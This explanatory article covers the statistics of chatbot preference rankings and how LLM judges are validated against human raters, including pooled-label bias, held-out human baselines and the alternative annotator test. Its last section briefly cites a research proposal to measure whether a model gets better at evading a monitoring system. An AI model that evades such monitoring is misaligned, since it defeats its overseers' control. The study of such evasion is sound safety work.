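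For mathematics and for prompts in Chinese, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to one fitted on many votes. The method needed no votes on these prompts, but it had already been trained on 1.5 million votes. It may be less reliable for a specialist task unlike anything in that training data.

In January 2025, Frick and colleagues tested the method on Arena with a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. Its best version scored 1,389 and the best single model available to it scored 1,364, a 25-point lead that corresponds to a 54% win rate. All four versions of the router beat that model, so the method probably helped. But with only about 2,150 votes per version, picking the best of four equally good versions would add about 8 points by chance.

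Another approach is to share information between categories. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) assumes that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain most of a model's scores across tasks. In a test with ten Arena categories and thirty models, this method identified the top models better than ranking each category separately when votes were scarce. It also reports when the votes are inconclusive about whether a model belongs in the top group.

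All these methods still average over people who send the same prompt. If one parent wants a short bedtime explanation of why the sky is blue and another wants a detailed one, both would get the same model ranking, even if it were computed for that prompt alone.

### What an average can predict

The overall ranking remains useful as a measure of average preference. A company that must give all its customers the same model can reasonably start at the top of the list, provided its customers and their prompts resemble Arena's. In the divided population, a is the right choice for such a company, because 60% of users prefer it to any alternative. A company that could offer two models should choose a and f, but the top two models in the ranking are a and b.

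Average preference poorly predicts what a particular person will choose. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tables and other features, and how widely those values vary. For instance, the average person slightly preferred an answer with a table, but 42% preferred the same answer without one. The researchers then simulated 1,000 users choosing among ten models. For 53% of them, the best model was not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was best on average.

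A program that picked the best answer for an average user from the ten models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 54% of the time. When it also used information about the user's tastes, it won 65% of the time. Some of that gain came from having ten answers to choose from, because picking among ten Gemini answers with the same information won 61% of the time.

No real person judged the program's choices, and Fradkin and colleagues did not follow individual voters. Some of the variation they treat as differences between people may therefore be inconsistency within each person. If so, a real service would gain less from learning its users' tastes.

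Gârbacea and colleagues fitted a separate ranking for each of 115 frequent voters and compared it with the overall ranking. The correlation averaged 0.43 using Elo scores and only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores. They conclude that the overall ranking misrepresents most users, but they had too little data on each voter.

Each person in the study submitted an average of 59 prompts for comparisons among 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of that person's votes. A score based on so few votes would have a standard error of more than 140 points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, even someone who shared the average preferences exactly would produce a ranking whose correlation with the average ranking was only about 0.57. The Elo and Bradley–Terry results also differed widely, although they came from the same votes, which suggests that the personal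 rankings were unstable. The study therefore doesn't show that most people disagree with the average, because one person's ranking is hard to learn from a few dozen votes.

Overall scores are also a poor way to tell which of two related models is better when they are closely matched. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a lab that wants to know how often a new model beats a closely related one. With 3,000 votes against unrelated models, the estimated win rate was typically off by 2.7 percentage points, and most of that error would remain however many of these votes the lab added. About 260 direct votes between the two models gave a nearly as accurate estimate, with a typical error of 3 points, and 3,000 direct votes reduced the error to 0.9 points.

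## Why an automated judge can seem to match human raters

Developers who use an LLM judge in place of human voters usually justify this choice by saying that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. Many studies support this claim by comparing how often the judge matches a pooled label with how often one person matches another. The comparison is uneven because a pooled label is easier to match, so the judge's agreement rate can equal the human rate even if the judge isn't as good as a person.

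### The 2023 comparison

The claim goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-bench. In that study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Because GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdicts conflicted.

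| Votes compared | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First question, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| First question, ties dropped | 85% | 81% |
| Follow-up, ties counted | 66% | 67% |
| Follow-up, ties dropped | 85% | 82% |

The well-known figures are 85% for GPT-4 and 81% for people. Dropping ties removed about a third of the comparisons behind each figure, so GPT-4 did not gain by skipping more of the hard items than people did. But its four-point lead is small. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the lead has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same people and questions recur. The data support rough parity between GPT-4 and human raters in 2023, when judging models that newer ones have long since replaced.

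This comparison did not pool votes. It scored GPT-4 against one randomly chosen person at a time, which is fair to both sides. Still, an appendix warns that agreement among people can be a low standard. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two people out of three. A judge that always picked the most popular label would have matched individual votes 90% of the time on the first question, without ties, compared with GPT-4's 85%. (The 90% is somewhat too high, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.)

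When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. The explanations may have pointed out things people had missed, or may have persuaded them by being fluent.

### What pooling adds

Suppose that every item has a right answer, A or B, and that each rater picks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. The judge is also right 80% of the time. As in earlier examples, two raters agree on 68% of items.

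A researcher now pools three people's votes by majority. The majority is right when at least two of the three are right:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

The judge matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%.

The researcher would report 74% for the judge and 68% for people, although the two are equally good. The judge scores higher only because pooling three people's labels gave it a more reliable target. A fourth person scored against the same three-person majority would also reach 74%, which is the matched human baseline. With a real panel, researchers compute it by holding out each rater in turn and scoring that person against the pooled label of the others.

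The held-out person's own vote must not count towards the pooled label. In a panel of three, a rater whose vote counts matches the majority unless the other two both disagree with them, which happens on 16% of items. That rater would score 84%, and the judge would look ten points worse than people instead of six points better.

The table extends the example to other panels and judges.

| Label to match | Held-out human, right 80% of the time | Judge right 73% of the time | Judge that is always right |
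|---|---|---|---|
| One person's vote | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 74% | 68% | 90% |
| Majority of five | 77% | 70% | 94% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 80% | 73% | 100% |

A judge that is right 73% of the time is clearly worse than a person, but it agrees with the majority label of three people 68% of the time, as often as two people agree with each other. A perfect judge agrees with that majority 90% of the time. The agreement rate between two people is therefore not an upper limit on a judge's agreement with a pooled label, and a judge that exceeds it may still be worse than a person.

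This mismatch persists in recent work. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared the persuasiveness of two arguments. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, and the LLM judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, which the study describes as substantially above the human figure. On average, 65.2% of people were on the majority's side. If the judge was equally likely to match large and small majorities, it agreed with a single person about

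0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 = 57%

of the time. On that estimate, nearly all of the 16-point lead disappears. The study also ran a fairer test, in which one person leaves the pool and competes with the judge.

Pooling labels also raises kappa. If raters' errors are independent and a pair of raters has a kappa of κ, one rater and a fully reliable pooled label have a kappa of about √κ. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with labels pooled from five experts. The validity judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the pooled labels, and pairs of experts had kappas from 0.82 to 0.91. The square roots of 0.82 and 0.91 are about 0.91 and 0.95, so a held-out expert would probably have matched the pooled labels more closely than the judge did, although the paper concludes that the judge is comparable to a human.

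### Sorting items by how far people agree

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, showed that an overall agreement score can hide where a judge does well. In MNLI, one of the datasets they used, each item has labels from five people for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, and the human majority. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, alpha was 1.00 among people but only 0.83 for the judge. Where at most three agreed, it was 0.04 among people and 0.37 for the judge.

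The judge appeared to match people overall because, on disputed items, it agreed with them much more than they agreed with each other. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion, and they reproduced it with a simulated judge that labels at random. If two people disagree on a two-way choice, any label must match one of them, so even a random judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other on those items.

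They found the same pattern in a small sample of preference votes from MT-bench, covering 126 items with at least three human votes each. When their results for three pairs of models are added together, GPT-4 matched the majority on about 70% of items but a single person on only 65%. It matched the majority on 40 of the 51 items where people were unanimous (78%) and on 39 of the 59 where the majority held between 60% and 80% of the votes (66%).

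Elangovan and colleagues conclude that judges fall behind people on items where people are certain. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because sorting items by the raters' own votes guarantees that people score 100% on the unanimous ones. The earlier example, in which the judge is a fourth human as good as the three raters, shows how large this effect can be.

| Items | Share of items | Two of the three raters agree | The fourth human matches the majority |
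|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 52% | 100% | 79% |
| Raters split 2 to 1 | 48% | 33% | 68% |
| All items | 100% | 68% | 74% |

The fourth human looks much worse than the others on unanimous items and twice as good on split ones. Every item in the example is equally hard, and the raters split on some rather than others only by chance. A fair comparison needs a held-out human on each group of items, whose votes were not used to sort the items into groups.

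For questions of taste, Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing the spread of labels instead. They group items by their most common human label. Within each group, they compare the human shares, such as 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for a tie, with the judge's shares on the same items. Their measure, a binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The measure doesn't penalize a judge for reproducing a real split among raters. But a judge could call ties on the wrong items and still score 0, so they recommend reporting agreement as well.

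### A held-out human on three benchmarks

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied the matched baseline to three studies from software engineering. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of code. In another, six people rated how well 400 commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change) explained what changed and why. In the last, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. All three studies used five-point scales, so the results concern scores rather than votes between two outputs.

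The researchers took the judge that each original study had found to be best: GPT-4-turbo for descriptions, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They pooled human ratings by taking the median and measured agreement with a weighted version of Krippendorff's alpha. They then compared two gaps:

raw gap = (agreement among people) − (judge's agreement with the pooled label)

matched gap = (held-out human's agreement with the others' pooled label) − (judge's agreement with the pooled label).

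A negative gap favours the judge. The table gives the agreement figures over all items, including those for three models released in 2026.

| Ratings | Among people | Held-out human | Best original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java descriptions, content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java descriptions, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
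| Java descriptions, fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python descriptions, content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Python descriptions, conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Python descriptions, fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
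| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges scored below the held-out human in all nine rows. They also trailed in the raw comparison in seven, so the choice of baseline changed the winner in only two. On why a change was made, GPT-4 scored 0.75, above the 0.69 among people but below the held-out human's 0.78. On readability, Mistral Large was 0.05 above people but 0.12 below the held-out human. The judge's lead disappeared in both rows, but a human lead is only likely because neither gap with the held-out human was statistically significant.

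In a check that did not pool ratings, He and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater and compared it with individual people. People agreed with one another more than with the judge in all nine rows, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in every row except readability.

Pooling matters more in larger panels. The code descriptions had three raters, so holding one out leaves only two, and the median of two ratings is little more reliable than a single rating. The held-out human's score was therefore only 0.02 to 0.06 above the agreement among people, compared with 0.17 for the nine readability raters.

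### Does the judge win on disputed items?

He and colleagues also sorted commit messages by how much people agreed on them. For half of the messages, people's ratings on the "why" criterion differed by at least two points. On these messages, agreement was 0.40 among people and 0.63 between GPT-4 and the pooled label, which gave GPT-4 an apparent lead of 0.24 before rounding. A held-out human's agreement with the pooled label was 0.57, so GPT-4's lead on the same comparison was only 0.06 and not statistically significant.

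Even that comparison favours the judge, because the same ratings select the items and supply the human baseline. He and colleagues tested for this in two ways. For commit messages, they split the six raters into two groups of three, using one group to find disputed messages and only the other to score GPT-4 and a held-out human. GPT-4's lead over the human averaged 0.03 across all 20 ways of choosing the groups.

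The code descriptions had too few raters to divide, so the researchers held out one of the three and scored that person as if they were the judge. They called a description disputed if the other two raters disagreed about it. In the ordinary comparison, GPT-4-turbo had led people by 0.43 on the content of disputed descriptions for both Java and Python. The held-out rater led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same descriptions and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

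An ordinary rater can therefore seem far better than other people at settling disputes just because that rater took no part in choosing the items, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence of better judgement.

The same bias exaggerates the judge's failures on items where people agree. The researchers also sorted the items using only the other raters' labels before scoring the held-out rater. On unanimous commit messages, the held-out human's agreement then fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why, though GPT-4's was still significantly lower. On readable code with high agreement, Mistral Large's shortfall fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. The same bias probably explains part of the weakness that Elangovan and colleagues saw on unanimous items.

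### Newer models and a single score

The three 2026 models each scored significantly below the held-out human in all nine rows, and none beat the original judge in more than four. But the test favours the original judges. Each was chosen as the best of several candidates on the same data, so its score includes some luck, and the researchers reused the original prompts without adapting them to the new models.

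Differences that would not affect a vote can also lower agreement on a scale. If a judge gives every description one point less than people do, alpha falls, but the judge would still choose the same winner as people from any two descriptions. This could explain some very low figures, such as GPT-5.5's −0.01 for the conciseness of Java descriptions. The study shows that these judges do not reproduce people's scores, but this does not establish how closely they would reproduce people's preferences between two outputs.

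CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two methods that combine several LLM judgements, agreed with the pooled label on readability at 0.52 and 0.46 respectively. The held-out human's agreement was 0.40, but neither difference was significant. CodeVisionary's lead became significant when both the groups and the pooled label came from the other eight raters. A judge can therefore be closer to a panel's typical opinion than a typical member is. However, SE-Jury's agreement was −0.04 on why a commit was made.

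To rank judges with one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which compares scores with individual ratings and needs no pooled label. For item i, let J_i be the judge's average distance from the human ratings, C_i the average distance between two people, and R_i the average distance of a scorer who draws ratings at random from the overall distribution. Then

HCA = Σ w_i (R_i − J_i) / Σ w_i (R_i − C_i), where w_i = max(0, R_i − C_i).

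On this scale, random scoring gets 0 and the level of agreement among people gets 1. Each item's weight, w_i, is large when people agree and zero when their scores are as far apart as random scores would be. On the "why" criterion, disputed messages make up 50% of the items but get 17% of the weight. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on that criterion, and QwQ-32B, an open model, scored highest, at 0.91.

The measure can exceed 1, despite its name. For example, if three people rate an item 4, 4 and 3, they differ from one another by 0.67 on average, while a judge that rates it 4 differs from them by only 0.33. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, where people agreed so little that the random and human reference points were close together. He and colleagues don't treat this score as evidence of better judgement.

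### Close calls are hard for everyone

Several studies report that automated judges do worse on items that divide people, or on outputs of similar quality. In the MT-bench study, agreement between GPT-4 and people, excluding ties, rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Much of that rise would happen with any judge, because if 60% of people prefer A on an item, no judge can match a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time.

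In UPHELD, the dataset of conversations by professional writers, Subasic and colleagues measured how well LLM judges matched the most common of five human labels. A judge that answered yes or no scored 0.93 when all five people agreed, 0.80 when three or four did, and about 0.76 when only two did. The corresponding human figures were 1.00, 0.69 and 0.47. The human figures must fall because the groups are defined by how many people chose the most common label, so they don't show what a sixth person would have scored.

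Unreliable labels alone probably explain only part of the judge's drop. In the two-way example with raters who are right 80% of the time, an equally accurate judge matches a unanimous panel of five on 80% of items and a divided panel on 75%, a drop of 5 points. The UPHELD judge dropped 13 points, from 93% on unanimous items to 80% on divided ones. The rest of its drop probably reflects items that are harder or more a matter of taste, which a held-out person would also struggle with. Someone could test this by using four of the five raters to sort the items by agreement, then scoring the fifth rater alongside the judge.

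In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human labels per item for open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". People rated 750 answers on a five-point scale and compared 500 pairs of answers. The researchers correlated the average human rating with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. Scores from all three types correlated less strongly with human ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed strongly.

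Correlations fall whenever the items become more alike, even if the judge is just as accurate on each one. If a judge's scores have a correlation of r with human averages, and we keep only items whose averages are u times as spread out, the correlation becomes about

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28 when the spread of scores is halved. Answers that divide people are affected too, because ratings scattered evenly from 1 to 5 always average about 3, which leaves little spread between the averages. Jiang and colleagues don't report a held-out human's correlation on the same subsets, so their result doesn't show that judges lose more accuracy there than a person would.

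When developers use a judge to compare leading models, most of the comparisons are close calls. The judge's overall agreement rate includes many easy items, so it overstates how reliably the judge will choose between two good answers. Agreement rates for single human votes overstate their reliability on close calls for the same reason.

### Whose agreement sets the baseline

A matched baseline also has to come from the same kind of people as the pooled label. SummEval contains 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers rated separately. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) scored the summaries with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The largest model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' mean rating and 0.04 with the crowd workers'.

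A held-out expert scored 0.76 against the other experts, and a held-out crowd worker scored 0.62 against the other crowd workers. The judge scored well below both baselines. But someone who compared the judge's score against the experts, 0.55, with the crowd baseline of 0.62 would conclude that it nearly matched human raters.

The experts' own mean rating correlated no better with the crowd's (0.07 at most), so the judge's low correlation with the crowd was not a sign of a weak judge. The crowd workers agreed well among themselves, but their ratings depended on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it. On MultiPref, by contrast, judges leaned slightly towards the crowd's labels.

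Raters must also work independently. SummEval's experts scored the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see one another's earlier scores. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The held-out expert's 0.76 therefore partly reflects experts adjusting to each other, and it sets a harder standard for the judge than independent experts would have.

Some automated judges do nearly match human raters in a fair comparison. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compares a judge with individual human experts, without pooling their votes, on choices of A, B or a tie. The mean kappa was 0.65 between the judge and an expert, close to the 0.70 between two experts.

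In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All followed the same written rules, and the students did not discuss difficult cases. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and more often than crowd workers did. The models also tended to disagree with one another on the texts that divided the students.

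GPT-5.5 helped draft the rules, which may have made them easier for language models to follow. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified one set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and models. Preference voters rarely have such rules, so the match between models and human raters may not carry over to their votes.

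## Tests for replacing human raters with a model

Scoring an LLM judge and a held-out human rater against the same target shows how the judge compares with people, but not how much worse the judge can acceptably be when it is much cheaper. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use that comparison to decide whether a model can replace a human rater. They recommend at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

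### The alternative annotator test

Suppose three people and a model have each labelled the same items A, B or tie. The researcher sets aside one person, rater j. For each item, the model and rater j each get a score equal to the share of the other two people who chose the same label. If those two people and the model chose A but rater j chose B, the model scores 1 and rater j scores 0. For numerical ratings, the researcher instead uses the distance from the other two people's ratings.

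The researcher then calculates two shares across the n items that rater j labelled:

ρ_model = share of items on which the model's score is at least as high as j's

ρ_human = share of items on which j's score is at least as high as the model's.

Equal scores count towards both shares, so together they usually exceed 1. The difference,

d = ρ_human − ρ_model,

is the share of items on which the person was strictly closer to the others, minus the share on which the model was.

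Because the model is cheaper, it may trail by up to an allowance, ε. To beat rater j, it must show convincingly that d is below ε. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, each of which is 1, 0 or −1. A strongly negative t favours the model. Suppose that over 100 items the person was closer on 20, the model was closer on 14, and they scored equally on 66. Then d is 0.06 and s is 0.58. With ε = 0.2, t is −2.4 and the p-value is about 0.009, so the model beats this rater. With ε = 0.1, t is only −0.7 and the model does not.

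The researcher repeats this for every person. Several tests on overlapping labels raise the chance of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. With m raters, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

p_(i) ≤ (i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

The test sorts the raters' p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own cut-off. For three raters the cut-offs are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The model beats the rater with the largest p-value that does not exceed its cut-off, and every rater with a smaller p-value. It passes if it beats at least half the raters, which means two of the three.

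Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance, ε, of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest ε because they cost the most. ε should be smaller when raters agree poorly.

### What happened on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-bench, the only one of the ten that consists of preferences between two models' outputs.

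Pairs of MT-bench's three experts gave the same label 66% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label on 68% of items. Comparing those percentages would put GPT-4o slightly ahead, but it would unevenly compare agreement with a pooled label against agreement between pairs of people. In the main analysis, GPT-4o did not beat any of the experts. However, each item had only about two raters, so setting one aside usually left only one person to match.

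When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, almost every model passed on almost every dataset above 0.3, and almost none passed below 0.05. Between those values, whether a model passes can depend on the ε a researcher picks. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the researcher can justify, so it is important to fix ε before seeing the results.

A model can also do well on the test by giving the most common label. In SummEval, the news-summary dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the article, so a model that always gave the top score would pass. Mistral 7B came closest to doing this. It had the highest average ρ_model on SummEval (0.62), although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. A model judging chatbot answers could also do well by always voting for the stronger of the two chatbots. Calderon and colleagues suggest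 giving more weight to items whose majority label is rare.

### How much worse a passing model can be

The allowance is in units of d, which are hard to interpret. A simple case translates them into accuracy. Suppose each item has a right answer, A or B, each of three people picks it with probability q, and the model picks it with probability a, all independently. When the person is right and the model is wrong, the other two people both side with the person with probability q² and with the model with probability (1 − q)². Working through the cases gives

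d = (2q − 1)(q − a).

The model can pass, given enough items, if d is below ε. The table shows how accurate it must be.

| Each person is right | Kappa between people | Model must exceed, ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 73% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 65% | 71% | 78% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 47% | 55% | 63% |
| 77% | 0.29 | 40% | 49% | 58% |

If experts are right 90% of the time and the allowance is the recommended 0.2, a model that is right only 66% of the time could pass with enough items. A coin toss could also pass wherever the table gives a figure below 50%. With only 100 items and the same experts and allowance, a model has to be right about 78% of the time to have an even chance of beating a given expert. Collecting more items makes the result more precise, but it also lets weaker models pass.

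This is why the agreement among the people matters. In a 2026 study that applied the test, three people agreed at a mean kappa of only 0.29, and the model passed against all three. One possible reason is that the model was more reliable than they were. In Calderon and colleagues' simulations, a model that was much more accurate than noisy raters passed even with ε at zero. A pass with a large ε would be much weaker evidence that the model is more reliable. The researchers recommend an ε of 0.1 or less and more items when agreement is low, and they want every study to publish its raters' agreement. Publishing d for each person with its margin of error would also help, because readers could then apply their own ε.

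Low agreement can also come from differences in taste. If a large pool of raters splits 60/40 on every item, a model that always gives the majority's answer is closer to the panel, on average, than any of its members. Its d is 0.2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.08, so it would pass without any allowance even though it never gives the answer the other 40% prefer.

### Mistakes that the panel shares

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as A or B, a judge that always gives the panel's majority label gets the highest possible score. The proof doesn't require the majority to be right. Suppose each person picks the better answer 90% of the time on 70% of items, but on the other 30% each person picks a long, confident, false answer 90% of the time. Two people would still agree on 82% of items.

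A judge that is always right has a d of −0.08 on the first group and 0.72 on the second, or 0.16 overall. With an ε of 0.1 or 0.15, it would fail however many items it judged. A judge that picks every false answer the majority picks has a d of −0.08 on both groups and would pass easily. The test therefore measures how closely a model matches these particular raters. Determining whether the raters are right requires another method, such as checking facts.

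Passing the test also does not show that the model's mistakes are independent of the panel's. If the model overlooks the same false claims as the human raters, a developer who adds its vote to three human votes will become more confident in the labels without making them more accurate.

The test compares the model with one person at a time, so a model that passes may still be a poor replacement for several people. In the earlier example, pooling three people who were each right 80% of the time raised accuracy to about 90%. Pooling repeated runs of a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives the same answer would leave accuracy at 80%. The model could replace one of the three people, but replacing all three would raise the error rate from about 10% to 20%.

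### When more than one rating is acceptable

The alternative annotator test uses the single label each person gave. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question this practice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (since retitled to end in "under Rating Indeterminacy"). Someone who finds two ratings reasonable usually has to pick one, and the record does not show that the other was acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues call this a forced choice. People could instead select every rating they consider reasonable, which gives a response set.

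They describe the recorded labels on an item as the product of three things:

O = F × E × θ.

Here θ lists the share of people who would accept each possible set of ratings after careful thought. E gives the probability that a lapse of attention changes the set, and F gives the probability that a person picks each option from the set. O is the resulting share of votes for each option.

A forced choice between two answers hides how many raters would accept either one. In one hypothetical group of raters, 60% accept only answer A and 40% accept only B. In another, 30% accept only A, 10% accept only B, and 60% accept either and choose by coin toss. If no rater has a lapse of attention, both groups vote 60/40 for A. But a judge that picks B has picked an answer that 40% of the first group and 70% of the second would accept.

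The habits in F can also make two raters with the same views look opposed. Suppose that, over repeated runs, a judge finds the same answers acceptable as often as the second group does, but picks A in only 10% of the cases where both answers are acceptable. It then votes for A 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 36% of the time, against the group's 60%. A developer would conclude that the judge prefers B and people prefer A, when the judge and the group differ only in how they choose between two acceptable answers. Another judge with quite different views could match the group's 60% by chance.

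Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question can solve the problem if the instructions tell people to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The problem is harder to fix for preference votes, because A, B and tie form seven possible response sets, including "A or tie", and a tie button alone cannot record them all. People also use the tie button differently. One image rater called 48 ties and another called seven on the same pairs.

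Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect with five commercial language models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by standard validation performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several acceptable ratings. The two methods can score a judge differently on a borderline comment. Suppose 20% of people accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic", and 40% accept both but say "not toxic" three times out of four. Then only 30% of the votes are for "toxic", although 60% of people accept that rating. A judge that flags the comment is wrong according to the majority vote, but right if the developer wants to catch every comment that most people would accept as toxic.

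The 34% comes from one toxicity dataset, so we cannot use it to estimate how much worse a judge of chatbot answers might be. We also cannot determine F from forced-choice votes alone. To recover the response sets, a researcher must either assume how people choose between acceptable ratings or ask some of the raters again in the response-set format.

### Scoring one 60/40 item

Even with ordinary votes, a developer can score a judge against the soft label instead of reducing a divided item to one winner. For example, if 60% of the rater pool prefers A on an item and 40% prefers B, the developer can run each judge on that item many times. The last column adds the squared differences between the judge's shares and the pool's, so 0 is a perfect match.

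| Judge's answers | Matches the majority | Matches a random person | Squared distance from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 60% | 0.32 |
| A on 90% of runs | 90% | 58% | 0.18 |
| A on 60% of runs | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Always B | 0% | 40% | 0.72 |

When judges are scored against the majority label, the first judge, which always chooses A, scores highest. The third scores only 60%, although its choices split in exactly the same proportions as the raters'. Comparing each judge with individual raters, as in the alternative annotator test, narrows the differences, but always choosing A still scores best. Only measuring the distance between the judge's shares and the raters' shares gives the best score to a judge that reports the split.

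A second panel is a fairer human baseline than a single person, because its soft label can reflect a split. One person gives one label, so a person drawn from this pool has an average squared distance of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. The judge that always answers A does better, at 0.32, even though its answers never reflect disagreement. Panels also need to be reasonably large. Against a soft label from only five people, even the third judge would have an average squared distance of about 0.10.

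Which score is better depends on what the judge is used for. Always picking the majority's favourite is sensible when choosing a single answer to show a user, but it can be badly misleading when estimating win rates. Suppose model i gets 60% of people's votes against model j on 55% of items and 10% on the rest. Overall, i gets only 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 37.5% of votes, so people prefer j. A judge that matches the majority on every item would give i 55% of the wins and rank it first.

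### Safety proposals that experts and models judged

LLM judges look worse on a task that calls for expert judgement than on many of Calderon and colleagues' datasets. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. One proposal would measure whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system after seeing how that system behaves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

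Four researchers scored the proposals for each question alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. The researcher's preference in each pair is the label a model has to match.

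The estimated human score on these pairs is 77%. It is based on held-out researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, which different people may have scored, so Baig and colleagues simulated the comparison. Suppose the label favours proposal X over proposal Y, and two held-out researchers gave X scores of 3 and 4, while two gave Y scores of 2 and 4. Matching each score for X with each score for Y gives two comparisons that favour X, one that favours Y and one tie. Baig and colleagues drop the tie, so two of the three remaining comparisons agree with the label.

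The comparison is matched, because people and models are scored against the same labels, but the 77% human score is approximate. Baig and colleagues think it is slightly too low, since two people may use the five-point scale differently. Dropping ties, however, raises it. Seven pairs produced only ties, and counting those as guesses would lower the score to about 75%. The researchers also justified their filters partly by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data. Other ways of limiting repeated proposals gave human scores from 70% to 82%.

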